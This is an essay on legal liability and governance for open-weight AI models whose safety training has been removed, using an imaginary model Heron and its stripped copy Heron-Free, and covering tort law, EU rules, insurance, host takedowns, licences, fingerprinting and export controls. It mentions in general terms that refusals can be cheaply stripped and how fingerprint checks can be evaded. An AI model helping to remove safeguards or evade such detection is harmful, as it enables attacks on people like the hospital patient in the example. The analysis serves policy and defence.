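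This reply works well for accidents, where the buyer or insurer bears much of the loss, but badly for deliberate misuse. A company that loses its data to someone using Heron-Free never chose the model and had no reason to read its certificate. The worst-case result protects that company only if the publisher, a host or a government acts on it, preferably before the weights are public.

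## Who is liable when a stripped model does harm

Suppose a criminal downloads Heron-Free, the copy of the imaginary model Heron that a pseudonymous hobbyist stripped of its safety training and uploaded to a platform. The criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network and shuts down equipment a patient depends on. The patient survives with permanent injuries, and her medical costs and lost earnings come to $10 million.

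In the United States she would rely mainly on tort law, the mostly state-made law that lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them. In the European Union she might also use new product liability rules that start to apply on 9 December 2026. In either place, the people most to blame are probably the least able to pay, so her lawyers would seriously consider suing the company that published Heron.

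Her claim is stronger because her injury is physical. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) explain that American tort law generally blocks claims for purely financial harm. If the criminal had only stolen money, the victim might have had no negligence claim against the publisher.

### The criminal and the hobbyist

Someone who uses a stripped model in a deliberate attack is clearly liable for the harm, but collecting damages is hard. The police may never identify the attacker, the attacker may have no assets, and liability insurance usually excludes deliberate crimes.

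The hobbyist did not attack anyone, so the patient would have to prove negligence by showing that the hobbyist owed her a duty of reasonable care, broke it, and thereby caused her injury. Giving the model away for free is a weak defense. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that the supposed immunity of open-source developers draws on a discredited theory that charities should not have to pay for the harm they do.

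In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compares donated code with donated food. Under traditional tort law, a charitable motive did not reduce a donor's liability for tainted food. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. The American food donation law of 1996, for instance, protects people who give in good faith but not those who are grossly negligent. A similar rule for models would protect a volunteer who accidentally weakened Heron's refusals much more readily than someone who removed them on purpose.

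Even if she wins against both, she may collect nothing. Say a jury awards her $10 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the criminal, 25% to the hobbyist, 10% to the publisher and 5% to the platform. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, she would get $1.5 million from the publisher and the platform. In states that let her collect everything from any one defendant, the publisher could have to pay the full $10 million despite being only 10% at fault.

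### Does the publisher owe the patient a duty?

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. The publisher would first reply that the patient was harmed only after one stranger removed the safety training and another committed a crime.

A later crime by someone else can relieve a careless person of liability, but it usually doesn't if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's supreme court held that someone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against others stealing it and using it to kill people. The model's publisher would prefer to be compared with a car dealer, who has no duty to check that customers hold driving licences. Courts are reluctant to let juries treat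 an ordinary sale as careless just because the buyer might later do harm.

Heron falls somewhere between cars and anthrax. Most people will use it for harmless work, such as writing software, which makes it more like a car. But the more a stripped copy lets its user do things they couldn't do otherwise, the more it resembles anthrax.

It is easier to show that the publisher could have foreseen Heron-Free, since thousands of stripped models are already public. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have found versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of the danger. A publisher that stripped Heron for its own tests would find it even harder to claim that it was surprised.

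Even when harm is foreseeable, judges can refuse to recognise a duty if they think liability would burden the community too much. Ramakrishnan rejects the view of some in the industry that developers of general models should never be liable for misuse, but leaves open how far their liability should go.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a narrow defence for developers whose safeguards a user has defeated with a sophisticated attack. The developer would have to prove who the user was and that they bypassed the safeguards, and possibly that the safeguards had been good enough. Heron's publisher would not qualify, because stripping takes little skill and the hobbyist is anonymous. Most other publishers of weights would not qualify either.

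According to Nobel and colleagues, a publisher could argue that nobody can be negligent for failing to do the impossible. This is a defence against a claim that the model's refusals were too weak, but not against a claim that publishing the model was negligent. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case which recognised that a drug company can breach its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Heron is useful to many people, so a court would have to weigh those uses against the danger.

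The publisher's licence would probably supply Heron "as is" and disclaim all liability. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract between a developer and a firm that adapts its model can affect which of them bears the risk. But the patient never agreed to any licence, and industry practice may matter more to her. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, courts usually treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If worst-case testing becomes common, a publisher that skips it will be easier to sue.

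### When is leaving out a precaution careless?

A common way to judge carelessness is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars disagree about defining negligence this way, and jurors rarely do the arithmetic. The comparison is still useful for seeing what the parties would argue about.

Say that the publisher could have spent $2 million on filtering attack material out of Heron's training data, and that this would have cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.2%. The average saving is:

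(0.5% − 0.2%) × $1 billion = $3 million

The $2 million filter saves $3 million only if attackers who can't use Heron give up. If an equally capable stripped model is already available, some will use that one instead. The filter then prevents less harm, and leaving it out looks less careless.

| Share of the prevented attacks that would happen anyway | Average harm avoided | Is the $2 million precaution worth it? |
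|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | Yes |
| One-third | $2 million | It breaks even |
| Half | $1.5 million | No |
| Nine-tenths | $300,000 | No |

On these figures, the publisher wins this part of the argument if more than a third of the attackers would have switched to another model, so it doesn't have to show that its model made no difference.

The fact that another stripped model was already available also helps the publisher when the patient tries to prove causation. Even if leaving out the filter was careless, she has to show that the omission led to her injury. The publisher will say that the criminal would have attacked the hospital with another model and done the same damage.

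This defence is not fully satisfactory, because every publisher after the first can use it. If five companies publish equally dangerous models in the same month, each can point to the other four. A court could ask whether all five should have done more. Judges have long held that a whole industry can be careless, most famously in a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked radios. That reasoning defeats the excuse that everyone else behaves the same way, but it doesn't prove that one publisher's filter would have saved this patient.

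The type of precaution also matters. Another $2 million of refusal training would leave the risk close to 0.5% if a hobbyist could cheaply undo it. The filter might also make Heron worse at ordinary programming. If honest users lost $1.5 million in benefits, the filter would cost $3.5 million in total and would no longer be worth it, even with no rival model. Negligence can count benefits to other people, which Ramakrishnan considers a major advantage over stricter rules.

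All these sums depend on numbers that nobody knows well. A worst-case test would at least give a jury more than a guess about what Heron could do with its safety training removed.

### Is a stripped model a defective product?

American product liability law would let the patient argue about Heron itself instead of the publisher's conduct. She would first have to show that Heron is a product. Ramakrishnan says no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product or a service. Courts have reached different answers in particular cases:

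- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed a user's suicide, a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.
- In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court treated a ride-hailing app as a product.
- In 2023 a California trial court held that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them proceed.

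Another Lawfare article argues that courts should treat AI as a product, whether or not it is tangible, because it can do harm on a massive scale. The cases Ramakrishnan lists against AI companies, including *Raine v. OpenAI* and others over suicides and a killing, concern chatbots that the companies ran themselves, so they don't test whether a publisher is liable after a stranger has changed the weights.

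Product liability covers commercial distribution, so it is also difficult to apply to weights released for free. Ramakrishnan thinks the rules arguably cover a company that gives weights away for commercial advantage, such as selling more of its other products, but almost certainly not a publisher with no commercial motive. They probably wouldn't cover the hobbyist either, for the same reason.

If Heron does count as a product, the patient would claim that its design was defective. Under one California test, once she proves that the design caused her injury, the publisher must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. Better refusals would be a poor alternative design, since the hobbyist would have removed those too. Filtering the training data would be a better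 one, but Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that filtering removes only some of a coding model's hacking skill.

The publisher's best defence may be that someone else substantially altered the product after its release. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court ruled for the machine's manufacturer. It held that a manufacturer isn't liable when someone else deliberately bypasses a safety feature, even if the bypass was foreseeable, and this closely matches what happened with Heron-Free.

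New York has since allowed some exceptions. In a 1986 forklift case, the court accepted that a manufacturer may be liable if it purposely designed a machine to work without its guard. The patient could argue that publishers release weights so that people can change them. The publisher would answer that it wanted people to adapt Heron to new tasks, not to remove its refusals. In 1998 the same court allowed claims for failing to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. Such a claim would do little to help the patient, because neither the hobbyist nor the criminal needed a warning.

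Other states give more weight to foreseeability. New Jersey's supreme court held in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984) that a manufacturer can be liable after a substantial alteration if it should have foreseen the change and the original defect contributed to the injury. The patient's chances in court may therefore depend a good deal on which state the hospital is in.

### The platform and the missing evidence

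The platform that stored Heron-Free neither trained nor altered it. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold such a platform liable when misuse was foreseeable and the platform could have prevented it, but they warn that such liability might discourage companies from providing an essential service.

The patient's case would be much stronger if someone had reported Heron-Free a month before the attack and the platform had ignored the complaint. Deleting one file takes far less work than checking millions of uploads for missing refusals. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most effectively and cheaply, and that a developer's duty should depend on how much control it has over users. For hosts, this would support a duty to act on a credible report and a weaker duty, if any, to search uploads. The platform could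 still argue that the criminal would have found the file elsewhere.

It would also rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from most claims over material their users post. It is unclear whether that protection extends to model weights, which are working software as well as information.

The patient first has to prove that the criminal used Heron-Free. Ramakrishnan points out that this is harder with an open-weight model than with one that a company runs on its own servers, where it can log the model's use. This creates a perverse incentive, because the riskier way to release a model also leaves victims with less evidence. Nobel and colleagues similarly conclude that publishing dangerous weights may carry the least legal risk.

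Courts sometimes ease the burden of proof for victims. In lawsuits over DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy, California let victims sue several manufacturers without proving which one had made the pills. The manufacturers paid according to their market shares. This approach is a poor fit for stripped models because, unlike DES pills, which were interchangeable, models differ in ability, and nobody has reliable figures for how many criminals use each one.

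The evidence problem also affects what publishers choose to find out. Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If Heron's publisher tests a stripped copy and finds that it is good at hacking, the patient's lawyers can use the report to prove that the publisher knew. A legal duty to test would remove most of the advantage of not testing, which is one reason Ramakrishnan thinks liability can't replace regulation before release.

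### The new European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles some questions that American courts have left open. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that businesses place on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product however the customer gets it. A victim must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain or explain, a court can presume a likely defect or causal link.

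Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. The patient would sue under that national law, since a directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another. In a country that missed the deadline, she would have to rely on its older rules, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

She would face an argument about whether the directive covers Heron. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that supplies open-source software commercially gets no exemption, so *How Should AI Liability Work* is too broad when it says that the European rules don't apply to open-source software. Charging for the weights or collecting users' personal data in return would usually make the supply commercial. A company that gives Heron away to attract customers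 to its paid service is harder to classify. The company could also argue that a bare file of weights is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

If the directive applies, the publisher will say that Heron was safe when it was released and that the hobbyist created the defect. The patient will reply that the ease of stripping was itself a defect, since a court must consider how people can be expected to use a product. If she wins that point, the criminal's involvement won't reduce what the publisher owes, because under the directive a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage.

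The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
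- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

This fits stripping much better than the AI Act's guideline, which depends on how much computing power a modifier uses. A company that stripped Heron over a weekend and sold the result could become its manufacturer. The hobbyist probably wouldn't, because putting a product on the market means supplying it as part of a commercial activity.

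The first condition could leave a publisher as the only manufacturer because it had been careful. If Heron's publisher had tested a stripped copy and described the danger in its risk assessment, the seller of Heron-Free could argue that the publisher had foreseen the change, so the modification wasn't substantial. A sensible court would probably avoid that result, but the wording allows the argument.

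Gomes expects the directive to make deployers of modified models liable. That would help someone injured by a commercial product built on Heron-Free, but not the patient, since the criminal ran the model privately. A platform that only stores free files would usually fall outside the directive too.

### Statutes for models that people can alter

California came closest to making publishers responsible for stripped copies. S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither a covered model nor a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, welcomed this duty as a step towards judging developers by their conduct.

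California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned one would have become the developer of a new model only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A hobbyist's stripped copy would therefore have remained a derivative of the publisher's model, though the publisher would have been liable only if it had been careless.

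The patient would have gained little from the bill. Heron was trained with too few operations to be covered, the bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general, not the patient, would have enforced the duty. Industry still fought the bill hard. CSIS reports that the bill's duties extended beyond developers to auditors and companies that supply computing power.

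S.B. 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make them liable for derivatives or let victims sue under it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law may still help people who bring ordinary negligence claims. If a developer's framework promises to test a stripped copy of its model and the developer doesn't do it, a jury is likely to hear about that.

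The AI LEAD Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would give people a federal right to sue AI developers, which Ramakrishnan describes as based on product liability principles. The bill would establish that AI systems are products, and a deployer that substantially modified one could take on a developer's liability. It is less clear whether that would apply to a hobbyist who only uploads a file. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

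Another approach is to offer protection from lawsuits in return for good behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this the "carrot" and gives outside audits and disclosure as examples of how a company might earn it. Gomes cites a 2025 proposal by Wong for tiered liability shields.

The tiers could give no protection to a publisher that skipped worst-case testing, limit the liability of one that passed an independent test, and reserve the fullest protection for volunteers whose models have little dangerous ability. Heron's publisher would then have a reason to find out what a stripped copy could do, which would offset the incentive to stay ignorant that Ramakrishnan describes. But protecting publishers reduces what people like the patient can recover from them. Legislators who want this protection should decide who compensates her instead,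 and should withdraw it from a publisher that hides a bad test result.

### Strict liability and companies that cannot pay

Some writers want developers to pay for serious harm even if they were careful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI with ultrahazardous activities, for which American law imposes strict liability. Under strict liability, the patient would not have to argue that a $2 million filter was worth its cost. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, adds that negligence law can't deal with dangers that no known precaution would prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a danger can itself be negligent.

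Existing law offers the patient little help. Courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. They also tend to exclude common activities, and more companies publish capable models every year. A legislature could change that, but it would have to say which abilities are dangerous enough to trigger strict liability, which is hard for hacking skills that defenders also need.

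Strict liability also works poorly when a disaster would cost far more than the publisher owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with assets of $5 billion is choosing a safety programme, and a catastrophe could cost $200 billion. The developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so its own expected loss is a small fraction of everyone else's.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Average harm to society | Average loss to the developer | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
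|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be far better for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant reason to adopt one of the two better programmes, because a careful developer may avoid liability altogether.

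The figures only partly support this. If a court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, which is better for it than the $60 million for the basic programme. But the comprehensive programme costs another $150 million and prevents a further $800 million of harm on average, so a court that weighs costs against benefits should require it. The developer would then go back to the basic programme, because the comprehensive programme's total cost of $200 million is more than it could ever expect to save. In this example, negligence works better than strict liability only if the court requires less care than a comparison of costs and benefits would justify.

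### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could put more money at stake. If premiums depended on a publisher's precautions, the publisher would pay for risks beyond its own assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive programme becomes the cheapest choice under strict liability once the developer and its insurers together stand to lose more than $37.5 billion, which is a great deal of cover for one company. Nuclear power is a rough precedent, since American law requires operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a major accident.

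Insurers would struggle to price this coverage. Ramakrishnan notes that people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways that the risk is hard to insure. Claims could also arrive together, because a single stripped model could help attackers break into hundreds of hospitals in the same month, whereas car crashes are mostly independent. An insurer could limit its exposure by capping payouts or refusing to cover stripped copies, which would leave the patient without the protection she needs.

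A requirement for every publisher would also drive out volunteers. Nobel and colleagues say that community projects typically lack the reserves or insurance to cover a lawsuit, and that blunt liability rules could leave the market to large companies. A threshold based on a model's tested ability would spare most of these projects. It would make more sense than one based on revenue alone, because a small company can publish a dangerous model.

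The patient's other hope is a public compensation fund, which could pay her without proof of which model the criminal used or who was careless. Ramakrishnan sees a case for government compensation but doubts that it should cover only injuries caused by AI, since someone injured in an ordinary cyberattack may need help just as much. A taxpayer-funded scheme would also give publishers no reason to be careful. Charging publishers according to how dangerous their models are in tests would give them some reason, provided that the government could make them pay.

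### Publishers beyond a court's reach

If Heron's publisher is a Chinese company with no American office or assets, the patient may have a good claim but no way to collect. She would first have to persuade an American court that it has power over the company. If she won, she would probably have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and Chinese courts have rarely enforced American ones. Tran (2026) argues that AI governance has neglected compensation for harm that crosses borders, even though such harm is built into the technology.

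The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. That would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but a company with no assets or operations there could ignore both the requirement and any judgment against it. The EU directive lets victims sue an importer or another local representative when the manufacturer is abroad. This works for a machine shipped into the EU, but there may be no importer when a criminal downloads weights directly from a foreign website.

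Liability would fall most heavily on American and European publishers with money, some of which may be the most careful. Large foreign publishers that sell services in those markets would also have business at risk there. Like limits on publication, liability could push users towards foreign models. Governments could reduce that effect by making local companies that sell access to those models partly liable, since these companies choose which models to offer and have assets that a court can seize.

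## Whether rules can reach a model after publication

Once someone publishes Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, a government can't recall it. The government still has power over many of the companies that store the model, run it and sell products built on it. How useful that power is depends on what the government is trying to achieve.

### Erasing copies, limiting commerce and slowing attackers

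People who argue about banning open models often confuse three aims: erasing every copy of a model, keeping it out of ordinary business, and slowing down the people most likely to do harm with it.

Erasing every copy is close to impossible. Suppose 10,000 people have Heron-Free, the version without safety training, and each is 99.9% likely to obey an order to delete it. The chance that all of them obey is about 0.005% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), and one surviving copy is enough to make more. Officials would also have to decide which derivatives the order covered. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counted over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. By August, the Qwen team's own figure was over 300,000, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), though the two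 counts may use different methods.

Keeping a model out of ordinary business is much easier than keeping it from dangerous users, because hospitals, banks and app stores mostly obey the law. MacCarthy, who wants open and closed models to face the same review, defends bans on this basis. The journalist Tony Peng had objected that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, and that a banned model would move to the criminal underground, where few ordinary users would go. This is a good defence of keeping models out of ordinary business, but it is less convincing about dangerous users, since smugglers have to move each gun separately but can easily copy a file.

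Slowing those users is still worth something if defenders can use the time, which is likelier with software flaws than with biological weapons.

| Tool | Erase every copy | Keep the model out of ordinary business | Slow a dangerous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by download sites | No | Partly | A little, and mostly the unskilled |
| Refusal by cloud companies to run the model | No | Largely | Yes, if the model is too big for a home computer |
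| Licence terms | No | Partly, among firms that check them | No |
| Export controls on published weights | No | Partly | Hardly |
| A ban on one kind of derivative | No | Largely | Somewhat, if possession is a crime |
| Conditions on access to a market | No | Largely, within that market | Hardly |

### What hosts can do, and what they do now

A download site can delete a model, label it or gate it. A label might warn a medical software firm that a modified version no longer refuses harmful requests. A gate makes people log in and accept conditions, or wait for the uploader's approval, before they get the files. A cloud company can go further and refuse to run the model.

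Hugging Face uses these powers unevenly. Stokel-Walker reports that the company's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM 5.3 that had been stripped of its safety training and that the uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Another stripped version by the same person stayed available with gated access, and other people's models advertised for cyberattacks also remained. The company did not answer questions about why it removed one and not the others.

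The word "designed" is part of the problem because it refers to intent. Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that the modifier wanted to attack anyone, so a host that looks for intent has to rely heavily on the model's name and description, which an uploader can change in a minute without changing the weights.

A host could test behaviour instead. It might send the same 200 harmful requests to Heron and Heron-Free, and gate Heron-Free if it refused far fewer. This would be cheap for small models and expensive for one the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a host could start with the most popular uploads. The test would also flag models whose safety training researchers had removed for good reasons, which is a reason to gate flagged models rather than delete them. However, anyone willing to lie could still get past a gate that requires only a click.

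Deletion is most effective against people who can't remove a model's safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could do so themselves, but that this was different from making such models available to everybody. Stokel-Walker adds that the issue has become more pressing since Nvidia, which organised the July industry letter, bought Hugging Face.

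MacCarthy argues that people would need either a site like Hugging Face or a cloud company to use a banned model, and that American law can reach both. This is too optimistic about small models, which people can share privately and run at home. It is more plausible for the largest models, though much depends on what the cloud company sells. A company that charges per request for Heron-Free knows what it is running, but one that rents out empty servers may not know what a customer has loaded onto them. Checking would mean inspecting the servers customers are using, which hospitals and law firms have good reason to refuse.

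### How licence restrictions disappear

Publishers can also try to control derivatives through a licence. Some use Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which allow people to modify and share a model but forbid certain uses, such as surveillance. Heron's publisher could forbid hacking and require anyone who shares a derivative to apply the same terms to it.

Most popular open models have no usage restrictions to pass on to later users. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that 61.4% of the top 500 open models use permissive licences. The most common, Apache 2.0, covers 223 models and grants such broad rights that it leaves no legal room to limit later use. Another 17.8% have custom licences that include rules on acceptable use, and Google's Gemma models, which make up 3.4%, have a separate use policy.

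When a model's licence restricts its use, the restrictions rarely carry over to applications built on the model. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) tracks licences from models on Hugging Face to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Licences written specifically for machine learning, including those that prohibit particular uses, survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application.

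The figure measures what licences state, not how developers behave. A developer may obey a ban on surveillance without copying it into the application's licence, or may copy the ban and ignore it. But the next person in the chain sees only the new licence. If the medical software firm replaces Heron's licence with Apache 2.0, a customer who builds on the firm's version could reasonably believe that no restriction applies. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats replacing a RAIL licence with an ordinary one as a recognisable kind of conflict that software could look for automatically.

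Even if a licence survives, someone has to enforce it. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that the benefit of these licences will depend on tools for checking whether users comply. Without such tools, licence terms mainly influence companies that have lawyers. The terms can also help a host, because a breach of the original licence gives it a simple reason to remove a derivative without judging how dangerous the model is.

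### Tracing a derivative to its parent

A host has to recognise derivatives before it can act on them. The hash that identifies a certified file also lets a host block new uploads of that exact file, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so the block misses modified copies.

A fingerprint is harder to evade because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Heron-Free's weights will closely resemble Heron's, and a host can compare them even if the uploader left the parent's name blank. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata* proposes a form of fingerprinting to fill in such missing records.

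The resemblance gets weaker as people change a model more, such as by training it much further or merging it with others. A modifier can also reorder a model's internal units without changing its answers, which defeats a simple comparison but not every comparison. If someone trains a new model on Heron's answers, the new model contains none of Heron's weights.

More importantly for regulators, a fingerprint shows where a model came from, not what it does. The doctors' note-taking tool and Heron-Free would both match Heron, so the host would still need to test their behaviour to tell them apart.

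A publisher could add a provenance mark, such as a digital signature on the original files or a hidden pattern in the weights. A signature lets a buyer confirm that a copy is Heron, but a missing signature proves little because every legitimate derivative would lack it too. A hidden pattern might survive light fine-tuning, but finding it requires access to the files or the model's answers, so it won't reveal a copy on a private laptop unless the police seize the laptop.

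These tools are most useful for keeping honest companies informed. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically show the licences of a model's sources and warn users when those licences conflict. The same page could show whether anyone had tested if a derivative still refuses harmful requests. Even basic records are missing at present, and the paper cites a finding that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets.

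### Export controls and the order against Anthropic

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. They work well for physical goods such as machines, which have to cross a border. US rules generally exempt published information and software, because people abroad can already get them.

The United States first tried to control weights directly in January 2025, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which covered only closed models. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required a licence to export them anywhere in the world, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It covered a closed model built on an open one only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25%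 of the total, whichever was higher. Removing Heron's safety training takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Each stronger open release could therefore exempt some closed models. The drafters evidently saw little point in restricting exports of models no more capable than those anyone could download. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the government does not currently enforce this control.

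On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time and switched the models off for every customer in the world. Its own foreign employees lost access too. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026).

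Access to a capability had crossed the border, as Tech Policy Press points out, but no weights had left the country. Whether that legally counts as an export is disputed, but the order worked at once because one company controlled access. If the department had sent the same letter to Heron's publisher a week after release, the publisher could have closed its own website, but that would not have affected the copies already downloaded.

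The order also shows how blunt a control on foreigners can be, even with a closed model. Cody argues that the order was hard to sustain while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere. Such a control would be blunter still with open weights, because publishing a file on the open internet makes it available in every country. A rule that required a licence to export Heron's weights would in effect require a licence to publish them. According to an article in Just Security, such controls would end open access by forcing developers to check every customer's identity, and would do little about misuse at home.

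Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. One is the period before release, when the publisher still holds the only copies. Another is the computing power needed to train the next model, which the United States is now restricting further. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double,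 to a year or more, if it loses access to these chips completely.

A rule that limits who can use AI chips could give defenders several extra months before the next Kimi model, but it does not affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people already have. It also delays safe models as much as dangerous ones, because it does not depend on what the chips are used to train.

### Are weights protected speech?

A US rule on publishing weights would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. If weights are speech, a law requiring permission before publication is a prior restraint, the kind of restriction American courts distrust most.

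The case for constitutional protection of models starts with computer programs. In the 1990s the US government required licences to export encryption software, and academics who wanted to publish theirs sued. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models are models of human expression and have a claim to be treated as pure speech. The government would then have to meet the strictest legal test to regulate them. The article doesn't conclude that they are beyond regulation.

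Another Lawfare article rejects the comparison between weights and source code. People read and write source code, it argues, but weights function only as instructions for a machine, and nobody learns an idea by reading billions of numbers. However, researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and some would say that publishing them is part of a scientific conversation.

Courts may treat a published model as speech and still allow some limits on it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, even though copies were already all over the internet. The court reasoned that the law was aimed at what the program did, not at what it expressed. On that reasoning, a rule about a model's hacking ability would be more likely to be upheld than one about the political views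 in its output.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but still classifies limits on the open release of models as an administrative prior restraint. A court could therefore strike down a government's licensing system even if it agreed that weights aren't protected. Building First Amendment protections into any such system, as Vagle proposes, would reduce that risk.

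Such protections could resemble the limits on film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must, within a short fixed time, either approve a film or go to court to stop it. The censor bears the burden of proof, and the court must rule promptly. Under similar rules, the government might get 30 days to test Heron. It would then have to either let the publisher go ahead or persuade a judge that the stripped version was too dangerous to release. This deadline would address the complaint that a slow assessor can block a model by doing nothing. But the judge would need to see evidence of the model's dangerous abilities, which the government might want to keep secret, so part of the hearing would probably have to be closed.

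A foreign company operating abroad, such as the Chinese publisher of Kimi, has no First Amendment rights of its own, but Americans have some right to receive what foreigners publish. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American researcher could use that case to challenge an order that blocked downloads of Kimi.

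### Bans on particular derivatives

Lawmakers have had more success with derivatives that have one harmful purpose. The EU's new ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images, also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In Britain, the government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 targeted models as well as apps. It set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government later proposed letting approved organisations legally test whether models can produce such images.

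Honest users lose almost nothing under these rules, and a host that finds such a model has no reason to keep it. A possession offence even covers someone who runs the model privately. If the police find the model, they can charge that person without having to prove which images it made.

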